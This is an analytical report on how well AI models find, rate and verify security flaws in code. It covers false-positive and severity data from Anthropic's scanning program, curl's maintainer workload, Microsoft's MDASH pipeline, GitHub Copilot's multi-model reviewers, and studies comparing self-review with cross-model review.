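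The models rated 55 of the 121 issues (45%) as high or critical. In a second round of checking, Echo ran automated proof-of-concept tests on those 55 and confirmed 31 at high severity (26% of the 121). The models also disagreed about an issue in a JavaScript package downloaded over 350 million times a month. GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behavior, Mythos rated it high and GLM-5.3 rated it critical. After testing, Echo rated it low.

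A pool that keeps the highest rating any reviewer gives would have listed that issue as critical. Under this rule, overrating accumulates by the same formula as false alarms. If each reviewer independently overrates a given flaw 20% of the time, at least one of three will do so 49% of the time.

### What Anthropic's checked findings show

The largest published count of checked findings comes from Anthropic, which has scanned open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models since late 2025. Anthropic calls every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability a candidate and pays six outside security firms to reproduce and assess some of them. In the table, the May candidate count comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the other May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), and the November figures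 from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

At face value, fewer than one in ten of the reviewed findings were false positives, a much lower rate than the patched-code test would suggest. Echo, whose analysis Help Net Security describes, doubts that the 1,900 reviewed findings were a random sample. Anthropic's own update supports this doubt. By then, the firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 candidates that Claude rated high or critical. These must make up most of the sample, and Claude may have been more confident in them than in the rest. By November, about 31,600 candidates still had no outside review.

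In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the public needs to know the false-alarm rate of such a model's unfiltered output to judge the model. The dashboard has since published many figures but not that rate.

Anthropic's definition of "valid" is also broader than a maintainer might expect. It includes real bugs that had already been reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or sit in code that users rarely reach. Anthropic describes the rate of valid reports as only one proxy for impact and calls the number of patches more reliable, though patches are slow to arrive.

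In the same update, the reviewers judged 165 (9%) of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical to be false positives. Another 493 (28%) were valid but less severe than Claude had rated them.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

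An AI reviewer can overstate a flaw's severity because severity depends on facts that aren't in the code. In the workflow software Temporal Server, Mythos reported a critical flaw that let an attacker control other users' workflows. According to Help Net Security, the maintainers rated it low, with a score of 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

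Duplicates also reached maintainers, even though all the candidates came from one company's program. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many findings Anthropic had sent to maintainers turned out to duplicate its other findings. Findings can become duplicates over time too. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

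A withdrawn finding is not necessarily a false positive, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Garrity doubted the high share of valid findings partly because, by September, Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings while maintainers had fixed only 202, but many of the 245 could describe real flaws.

Other companies report a wide range of error rates. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives across its products, though the rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. Cisco wrote that frontier models produce convincing claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cloudflare considers its false-positive rate with Mythos better than that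 of human testers, according to Anthropic. Each company decides for itself what counts as a false positive and how much to filter first, so these reports don't really contradict each other.

### The same 45 reports, 91% or 11% correct

The curl project shows how much depends on the definition. In early November 2026, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 "security vulnerabilities" in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts of the maintainers:

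| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one argued that curl should replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

If any real defect counts, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were correct, close to the share that Anthropic's outside firms judge valid. If only vulnerabilities count, 5 of 45 (11%) were correct. The security firms and the maintainers may therefore largely agree about the facts and still publish very different rates. The 11% also depends partly on curl's own rules, because the project recently raised the bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

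The earlier Mythos report on curl had the same weakness. Only one of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities held up, but it also described about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, by Stenberg's account. The models were good at finding bugs and much worse at judging whether an attacker could exploit them.

### The load on maintainers

Anyone can now run an AI reviewer on curl and send in the results, so the curl team in effect receives the pooled output of all their reviewers. Nobody merges or checks the reports across senders before the team gets them.

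In 2025 and early 2026, much of that output was junk. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the flood of bad reports led curl to close its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, ending its payments to people who found vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk from the same period in which Stenberg complained about low-quality reports but also said that AI tools sometimes find flaws that other tools missed.

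Report quality then improved faster than the team seems to have expected. By April, the curl team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Another 43% or so of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs. The remaining 40% or so were neither, and presumably included duplicates, which Stenberg says are now very detailed.

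The better reports increased the workload. According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day by late May, four to five times the rate of 2024. The team has to verify each claim and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, they also write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. A false positive takes less work because the team can stop after checking the claim. Stenberg was already working more than ever and worried about the health of the other maintainers.

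As one of several attempts to cope, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected a backlog afterwards, with more duplicates than usual, since many people would have found the same flaws during the break.

Maintainers can't ignore reports permanently, because some are important. In the autumn, one report described a flaw so serious that curl put out its next release a few weeks early. It was the project's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and the same release fixed 21 less severe ones. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 that curl had published in its whole history up to May.

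Since October 26, curl has handled low and medium vulnerabilities in public, where more people can help assess them. Attackers can also see those flaws before a fixed release is out. Stenberg considered dismissing low-severity flaws, but another organization could then assign the official catalogue number. He also says that many recent reports rely on odd combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, so fixing those flaws protects almost nobody.

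In an informal poll, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, git and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they see the same trend as curl. Anthropic says that several maintainers have described themselves as severely short of capacity, and that some asked it to slow down. High and critical flaws take two weeks to patch on average.

Some maintainers have asked for findings without outside review, and by November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers directly. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that these reports may contain false positives, and maintainers now have to check them themselves.

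## How combined systems check a finding before reporting it

Maintainers now do much of the checking that could happen before a report is sent. Systems that combine several reviewers therefore filter their findings first. They merge duplicates, ask the same model or a different one to re-read each finding, have agents argue about it, or run the software to see if the flaw is real. These filters can also discard real flaws, and few operators publish how many they discard.

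### The five stages of MDASH

Microsoft announced MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness, in May 2026. Several of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for automated bug finding and fixing. As Microsoft describes it, a finding goes through five stages:

1. **Prepare.** The system indexes the code and studies past commits to work out where an attacker could get in.
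2. **Scan.** More than 100 specialized agents look for flaws and write up candidates with their evidence.
3. **Validate.** Other agents argue for and against each candidate.
4. **Dedupe.** The system merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove.** The system builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it, for the types of flaw where this is possible.

One top model does the heavy reasoning, smaller and cheaper models do much of the debating, and a second top model gives an independent opinion.

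In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the lab behind MDASH, says the system uses many agents because a model that looks for every kind of flaw at once gets distracted. Each specialized agent therefore looks for only one kind. MDASH also always runs a general agent, which catches more than half of all the bugs, though Kim calls these relatively shallow.

### Merging duplicates

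This stage should merge overlapping reports into one entry per root cause. If the system fails to match two reports of the same flaw, somebody checks that flaw twice. Merging reports of two different flaws is more dangerous because nobody is likely to notice the mistake, and a developer may fix one flaw and close the entry while the other stays in the code.

Duplicates are hard to remove even with a careful process. Galea Curmi and Wilde re-examined the reports that models had dropped during the Conduit scans. After independent review and proof, 84 groups of reports still looked like new defects. A final audit found that most repeated defects already on the list, and only 27 defects were new.

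Missed matches also distort voting. If two reviewers report the same flaw but the system treats the reports as separate findings, each finding gets one vote, and a two-vote threshold removes both.

MDASH and the Conduit pipeline both check findings before merging duplicates. This means checking the same flaw several times, but it also gives a real flaw several chances to be confirmed. Models on Conduit often rejected one report of a defect after keeping another report of the same defect. If the pipeline had merged the reports first, a single wrong verdict could have dropped the defect from the results.

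### A second look by the same model

When the Conduit models re-read their own findings, they were instructed to read the whole file, trace the data and construct a concrete attack, and to treat a finding as probably false if they couldn't construct one. The models could read the code but not run it. Only the findings they marked as true went on to the next stage.

Galea Curmi and Wilde audited this step for 12 of the 24 models, with two scans each. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. A later review judged that 680 of these (55%) described real defects, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain.

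This overstates the loss, because many of the 680 were duplicates of reports the model had kept. After merging duplicates within each scan, the researchers counted 455 confirmed defects that a model had found and then thrown away, compared with 3,979 that the scans kept. Self-checking therefore lost about 10% of the real defects. A defect that two scans rejected counts twice in the 455. The 455 also seem to include ordinary bugs, because 3,979 almost exactly matches the total number of security flaws and ordinary bugs that these models found.

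The loss varied a lot between models. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Model | Reports dropped | Of which real | Share of real defects kept | False-report rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 98% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109 | 65 | 93% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 184 | 108 | 87% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 161 | 104 | 82% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 79% | 30.1% |
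| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 100 | 66 | 77% | 5.5% |

*(The false-report rates cover security findings only.)*

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same false-report rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro discarded 23% of the real defects it had found to reach that rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol discarded 2%. Comparing only their false-report rates would make them look equally good. DeepSeek V4 Flash did badly on both measures. It discarded a fifth of the real defects it had found, and 30% of the security findings it kept were false or unconfirmed.

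The 12 models dropped 1,350 reports in total, 118 of them without a recorded verdict. Based on the published counts, 97 of those 118 were real.

Self-checking removed 541 false reports but also lost 455 real defects, which is a bad trade if missing a defect does much more harm than reading a false report. Combining scans reduces the loss. Of all the real defects in the 1,350 dropped reports, only 27 were missing from the study's combined list, because other scans had kept the rest. But that list draws on far more scans than most teams would pay for, and a team with one model has no other model's reports to recover lost defects from.

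### Review by a different model

At this stage, a model that didn't write the finding reads the code and tries to refute it. Findings it can't refute go on to the next stage, which on Conduit was the proof of concept.

The study's false-report rates come from these two later steps, the review by a different model and the proof. For the worst model, they rejected or failed to settle about a third of the security findings that the model had already approved. Some models' approval of their own findings is therefore weak evidence that the findings are real. The study doesn't report how many findings the reviewing model rejected and how many failed at the proof, so it doesn't separately measure what the reviewing model contributed.

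This stage can fail when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the original model. In Fort's FreeBSD test, most runs wrongly flagged the fixed code, so a reviewer drawn from the tested models would often have confirmed a false alarm. The reviewer can also reject a real flaw, just as the original model can.

### Argument for and against

MDASH adds a debate. One agent plays the software's developer and defends the code, and another plays an exploit writer and argues that the flaw is worth fixing. Kim based the developer role on his team's experience reporting crashes, when developers often first replied that the behavior was intended and documented. The majority decides, but if the agents disagree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and checks it more thoroughly later.

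An agent acting as a defensive developer would have been useful for the Mythos report on curl, where the documentation already covered most of the claimed vulnerabilities. But the same agent can persuade the others to dismiss a real flaw. Documented behavior can still be dangerous, and agents that talk to each other sometimes agree too easily, as in the Anthropic experiment with 45 agents.

A failed refutation makes a finding more credible only if the debater is better at refuting false findings than real ones. Suppose half of the candidates are real, and the debater fails to refute 90% of the real ones. If it also fails to refute 30% of the false ones, 75% of the surviving findings are real. If it fails to refute 80% of the false ones, only 53% are real, barely more than the 50% before the debate. Microsoft gives the cheaper models much of this work but has published neither rate.

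### Proof of concept

The proof stage tries to turn a written claim into a program run that anybody can repeat. Kim says that a proof has to get an input to the faulty code and meet the conditions that trigger the fault there. For a flaw in a PDF viewer, MDASH would create a PDF file that crashes the viewer. For C and C++ programs, it can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program misuses memory.

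This is the strongest automatic filter because it doesn't rely on a model's opinion. But a crash shows only that some bug exists, not that it is the bug in the report or what an attacker could gain from it. Kim's lab is now working on generating full exploits automatically to show what an attacker could gain. To help establish that the crash comes from the reported bug, Galea Curmi and Wilde rank proofs. They place a proof that works on the vulnerable code below one that also stops working once the code is patched, and they rank confirmation by the maintainers or an official catalogue entry highest.

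Failing to prove a flaw is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. MDASH failed about 12% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, where every task contains a real flaw. In some of those failures, its approach was right but it formatted the input for the wrong testing tool.

Proving a finding can also take a lot of preparation. Many of MDASH's findings in clfs.sys, a Windows component that handles log files, looked less promising once somebody tried to build a log file that triggered them. Microsoft wrote a plugin that encodes the file format and the order of the validity checks, and credits it with part of the system's results on that component. Without such a plugin, a team would have had unproven candidates.

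### Flaws that can't be proved by running the code

MDASH tries to prove a flaw only "where the bug class admits it". Memory errors are the easiest to prove because they crash the program or trigger an AddressSanitizer alarm, while other flaws give no such signal.

Some findings need a measurement instead of a crash to confirm them. The login function described earlier reveals which accounts exist because it takes longer for real ones. A single run can't confirm that difference, which might vanish on a busy network. Kim lists this kind of leak, called a side channel, among the areas still very difficult for AI systems.

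Race conditions also depend on timing, since they occur only if two operations happen in an unlucky order. Among the Windows flaws that Microsoft describes in detail, one in the networking code requires an attacker to hit a narrow time window, while another, in a service that sets up encrypted connections, happens every time the right messages arrive. A hundred failed attempts to trigger a flaw would be good evidence against one like the second but not against one like the first.

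In other cases, running the program doesn't help confirm a finding unless somebody knows what the program should have done. A program that departs from its specification or breaks a business rule can run smoothly and still be insecure. Kim says that language models are not very good at checking code against a formal specification. Running the program doesn't help confirm a weak encryption algorithm either, because no particular input triggers the weakness.

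Finally, some proofs succeed on a developer's machine although a protection outside the source code blocks the attack on the deployed system.

Missing permission checks and similar flaws can still be confirmed. All 265 security flaws in the Conduit count passed the confirmation stage, and few of them were crashes. The largest groups were ways around the gateway's own rules (68) and ways to make the server contact the wrong host (55). In one published example, the proof sent a request through a local copy and checked whether it could reach the destination without being stopped by a host check. This works if somebody can write a test for the forbidden outcome.

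The proof requirement also affects which flaws are reported. Only one of the 265 flaws concerned cryptography. Conduit may have few such flaws, or the pipeline may have dropped them because no proof was possible. A system that reports only proven flaws will look very precise but tend to miss the same types of flaw every time. Reporting unprovable flaws too means relying on the models' unproven assessments of them.

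### Human triage

A person then gets the report, ideally with a working proof, and decides whether to fix the flaw, accept the risk or reject the report. That person can use facts the models don't have, such as how customers deploy the software.

Checking findings is the slowest stage. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, mentions a study by the security company Forescout that found 312 distinct candidate flaws in networking software. The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Testing and reviewing the candidates took about 80 more and confirmed 99 of them. That is about 15 minutes per candidate, or 48 minutes per confirmed flaw. If reviewers run out of time, any real flaws among the remaining candidates go unfixed.

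### Does the system or the model do the work?

Microsoft concludes from MDASH that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". It offers four results:

- On StorageDrive, the private practice driver mentioned earlier, MDASH found all 21 planted flaws in one run and reported no false positives.
- On old versions of clfs.sys, it found 96% of 28 past vulnerabilities, which is 27 of them. On tcpip.sys, the Windows networking component, it found all 7.
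- On CyberGym, it solved 88.45% of the 1,507 tasks, about five points more than the next entry on the leaderboard.
- Microsoft's engineers used it to find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical.

The 16 new vulnerabilities are the best evidence that MDASH is useful, because nobody could have given it the answers. Microsoft doesn't say how many candidates people had to reject to get them.

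The perfect scores come from small samples. If each flaw is an independent draw, a system with a true recall of 87% would still find all 21 planted flaws about one time in twenty, and a system with a recall of 65% would find all 7 past cases about as often. The tests on past cases may also be too easy. Microsoft built the specialized agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, so unless it left out the 35 test cases, some agents may have been built using the same flaws they were tested on. Microsoft warns that these scores don't predict how many future bugs MDASH will find.

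None of the four results separates the harness's effect from the model's. To separate them, Microsoft would have to run the same models with a simple harness, or the same harness with other models. The CyberGym leaderboard compares entries that can differ in both, and its tasks mostly test how well a system can confirm a reported flaw.

Microsoft also claims that "single-model systems" missed the two Windows flaws it describes in detail, but it doesn't show any run in which one did. It attributes the misses to evidence spread over many steps or files, and says the clue in both cases was a correct version of the same operation elsewhere in the code. This explanation supports reading widely and working in stages, but one model could do both, so it doesn't support using several models.

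The Conduit study supports a weaker version of the claim. A better prompt helped the weaker models much more than GPT-5.5, but yields still varied about tenfold among models running in the same agent software, so the model is clearly a major factor.

Microsoft has not published a test of MDASH with the same model in every role, which would help show how much the extra models contribute. The only figure for a component is Kim's remark that the general agent catches more than half of the bugs, which concerns specialization rather than the use of several models. The closest published comparison is from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and covers ordinary code review.

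### GitHub's eight reviewers

GitHub's Copilot reviews pull requests at three levels of effort, called Lite, Balanced and Max. Max runs eight reviewers. Pogorelec reports that they use three different models and that an additional reviewer checks and combines their findings. At least three of the eight must therefore share a model.

The two cheaper levels don't mix models among their reviewers, according to 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, a Korean news report on GitHub's announcement. GitHub's November 6 changelog, *Copilot code review* (2026), describes Balanced as using "three reviewer models", which sounds like three different ones. Either GitHub meant three copies of one model or the line-up changed during November.

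| Level | Reviewers | How it combines findings | Estimated issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 × GPT-5.6 Luna | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 min |
| Balanced | 3 × GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra checks them | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 min |
| Max | 8, across three models | Another reviewer checks them | 67% | $7.90 | 12 min |

GitHub directly compared mixed and single-model set-ups on ReviewBench, its own benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model set-up caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, while a mix of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. The single-model set-up could presumably spend its budget on repeated runs, so this test is fairer than most of those described earlier, which don't count the cost of the second model's extra run.

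The 4.9-point gain is substantial, but it probably slightly overstates the benefit of mixing models. As 송 explains, GitHub's mixed set-ups include the single-model ones as a special case, so the best mix can never score lower than the best single model. If GitHub chose the best set-up using the same 219 changes on which it reports results, some of the gain could be luck. A critical bug in a pull request is also not necessarily a security flaw, so the figure may not carry over to an audit.

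Comparing the levels doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because Max also has more reviewers and costs nearly seven times as much as Balanced. The estimates may not be comparable either, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including those of outside customers, but tested Max only on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

GitHub's announcement explains well why checking findings filters them better than voting on them. In its example, three reviewers look at a change to a product cache. All three correctly report that the code uses the wrong unit of time, and two correctly report that the cache keeps old data after a product is renamed. One wrongly reports that the program crashes if a product is missing, but a file outside the change already handles that case.

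A threshold of one vote lets the false report through, a threshold of two removes it and keeps both real bugs, and a threshold of three loses one of the real bugs. Nobody knows in advance which threshold suits a given change. A reviewer that opens the other file can drop the false report and keep both bugs, whatever the vote count. This takes more time and money, but GitHub says it produced better findings in its experiments. Even so, only 75% of the comments at the Balanced level pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three levels.

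As far as the published descriptions show, none of the three levels depends on a working proof, so Copilot's filter is mostly one model assessing other models' claims. However, GitHub (2026) announced in September that reviews can run shell commands to validate changes.

Copilot can also choose the level itself, based on the complexity and risk of each pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a changelog from November 17, describes this setting, called Adaptive, which might give a documentation update Lite and a change to login code Max. This saves money, but it sets the level before anyone has looked for flaws. In the Airbnb tests, Claude Opus 4.7 opened no files for some small, harmless-looking changes that contained vulnerabilities. If Adaptive made the same mistake, it would send those changes to the cheapest review.

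## Same-model and cross-model review of code written by AI

Copilot's reviewers often read code that an AI model wrote, sometimes the same model that is reviewing it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

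A model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. For example, it might have learned from C code to allocate memory for n items by multiplying n by the size of one item, without checking whether the multiplication overflows. It would then write the same unchecked multiplication and see nothing wrong with it in review. The code would contain mostly flaws that this reviewer finds hard to detect. A second model would help only if it didn't share the same tendency.

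### How often AI-written code is flawed

In October 2026, Veracode (2026), which sells code scanners, reported that the code of 18 language models passed its security tests 62% of the time on average, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The average in July was 56%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, describes the test. The models got ordinary programming tasks in four languages, with no mention of security, and Veracode checked the results for four kinds of flaw:

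| Kind of flaw | Passed, July | Passed, October |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Log injection happens when unfiltered user input ends up in a log file. To prevent it, a model has to follow the input through the whole program, while the usual fix for cross-site scripting is a familiar safe function. That may be why only the results for cross-site scripting improved noticeably.

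The headline gain doesn't fit this table. Vonk points out that the four October figures average only 50.4%. Different weights for the four categories could explain that, but no fixed weights can combine rises of 0.4 to 3 points into a rise of 6 points. Either the mix of tasks changed or the table covers different models from the headline. The models also changed between editions. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the summer edition, tested only 11, and six of those scored between 50% and 53%. Some of the gain may come from adding newer models.

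Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 code samples that seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout, wrote for security-sensitive tasks. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the analysis tool that checked the code. For 1,055 of the flaws, which they call formally proved, the tool used a solver, a program that searches for numbers meeting a set of conditions, to find a value that triggers the flaw. But in their example of a memory calculation, the solver may pick any value for n, and it doesn't check whether the rest of a program could ever pass such a value to the calculation. Such a proof shows that the code is unsafe for some input, but not that an attacker can exploit it.

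In a smaller test with five models and 50 tasks, explicitly telling the models to write secure code lowered the share of flawed samples only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower rate for code in public use. In an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness, although it is unclear from the wording whether this covers all the files or only the Python ones. The rates probably differ so much because Veracode and Blain and Noiseux chose tasks where a flaw is easy to make, while many files on GitHub contain nothing worth attacking. None of these figures shows whether human programmers would do better on the same tasks.

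Different models also seem to write many of the same flaws. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write Python scripts for three office tasks, such as sending emails to a list of people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed the nine scripts and reported 17 kinds of flaw. Nine appeared in code from all three models, and 14 in code from at least two.

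This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt limited Claude Code to five flaws per script and it reported five for each of the nine scripts. The three models' similar totals are therefore a poor measure of how safe their code was. Claude Code was also the only reviewer, so the kinds of flaws it tends to notice would show up in all three models' code.

### What makes a reviewer independent

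People who recommend an independent reviewer can mean different things:

- The reviewer works in a fresh session and hasn't seen the conversation in which the author wrote the code.
- The reviewer is a different model from the author.
- The reviewer gets only the code and doesn't know what the author was asked to do.

A second model in a separate tool normally starts with a fresh session, so if it finds more flaws, either the different model or the fresh session could be the reason. A reviewer that isn't shown the original request can also miss flaws. For example, if it doesn't know that only administrators may delete accounts, it can't tell that a permission check is missing.

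In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song Tae-Eun argues for reviewing AI-written code in a fresh session. A model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in its context and tends to approve the result. Song compares a fresh session to peer review by scientists who did not run the experiment.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports tests on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated code changes as more correct and less risky when the changes appeared to be their own. They also approved insecure changes more often, especially when the change came from an earlier turn in the same conversation.

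### What models catch in their own code

A fresh session can't help if the model doesn't understand the flaw. Blain and Noiseux asked each of five models to review the security of code it had written. All 89 samples had a formally proved flaw, and the models recognized 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own, Llama 3.3 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19, and GPT-4o 12 of 18.

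So these models can find at least some of the flaws in code they wrote. They also did far better than static analyzers. Six analyzers together flagged only 2 of the 90 samples with proved flaws, both times for a problem other than the proved flaw.

However, Blain and Noiseux report no results for clean code, so a model that calls everything vulnerable would get a perfect score. Some models do reject a lot of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 12 current models reviewed matching pairs of correct and buggy designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Mistral Large's 17 out of 17 could therefore reflect either accurate review or a tendency to flag code whether or not it is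 vulnerable.

Blain and Noiseux also didn't have a different model review the samples, so it's unclear whether the 19 missed flaws were hard to find in general or only for the models that wrote the code.

In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) studied mistaken edits that change what a program does without causing an error. Eleven models each converted 60 short functions from Python 2, an old version of the language, to Python 3, using three wordings of the request, which produced 1,980 edits. A third of the functions contained an operation that works differently in the two versions. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3.

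The models changed the behavior of these functions in 262 of 660 attempts (39.7%), but in only 7% of attempts on functions that needed no real conversion.

Reddy and colleagues then asked each model, in a separate call, whether its edit preserved the function's behavior. Of the 262 edits that had changed the behavior, the models approved 83 (31.7%). Favoritism is an unlikely explanation, because the models weren't told that the edits were their own and couldn't see the earlier conversation. They seem to have made the same mistake when editing and when reviewing. For example, one model correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions of Python, but concluded that the behavior was unchanged because the new code used the same division sign.

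The models differed widely in how often they approved their own bad edits. One approved all 25 of its bad edits, while six caught all of theirs. (The count is five in the abstract but six in the table.) Going by the published percentages, three models account for 70 of the 83 approvals, and the other eight together approved only 13 of 180. Whether self-review works therefore depends heavily on the model, and a team can't infer it from how well the model writes code, since the model with the most bad edits caught all of them.

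That last result is suspicious, though. The model changed the behavior of 38% of the functions that needed no real conversion, some as simple as adding two numbers. Another model with no missed edits did the same to 28%. A model that makes such basic mistakes and then catches all of them may just be answering "no" to nearly everything. The per-model miss rates can't rule this out because they cover only the edits that did change behavior.

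The functions were also at most ten lines long, and the mistakes were not security flaws. Like Blain and Noiseux, Reddy and colleagues had no model review another model's edits. They found that models tended to fail on the same functions, with an average correlation of 0.52 between two models' failure rates. A second model would often have made the same mistake, but this doesn't show whether it would have approved the mistake in review.

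### Song's experiment

The most direct comparison of same-model and cross-model review is Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted 150 errors, five in each text: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a failure to consider the real environment, a problem that makes it harder for a reader to understand or recover, and a missing feature.

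Song tested ten kinds of review. Each reviewed every text three times, for 900 sessions. The table gives recall and F1, averaged over sessions.

| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Yes | 28.3% | 27.1% |
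| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, sub-agent in a new session | Yes | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | Yes | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the second pass differed significantly from Claude's fresh-session review, and it was worse. The fresh-session review scored just 1.5 points higher than the same-session review, which could easily be chance. Song's reviewers had to list errors, while the models tested in *Self-Attribution Bias* had to give ratings and approvals. A model may have less room to be lenient when it has to find mistakes.

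Withholding the request had no clear effect either. It raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4, but Song didn't test these differences for significance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session, so using a different model was not enough to improve the review. However, Song reports results for Flash only as a single reviewer. Flash's findings overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, so it might still have helped as part of a pair.

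Song then compared pairs of reviews, all done with the same instructions and without the original request. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). This is better evidence for using a second model than most of the evidence described earlier because both pairs used the same number of reviews.

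But GPT-5.4 caught 64 errors by itself in that run, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. To test this, Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts without a failed session, the mixed pair caught 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, a difference of 4 percentage points that is not significant.

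Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs caught 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews caught 30.0% to 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair, so the finding that mixed pairs catch more errors is fairly solid. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the best figure only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors (43%). Independent reviewers with the same recall would both have missed 36%. The correlation between the two models' misses was about 0.31, close to the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured on true-or-false claims.

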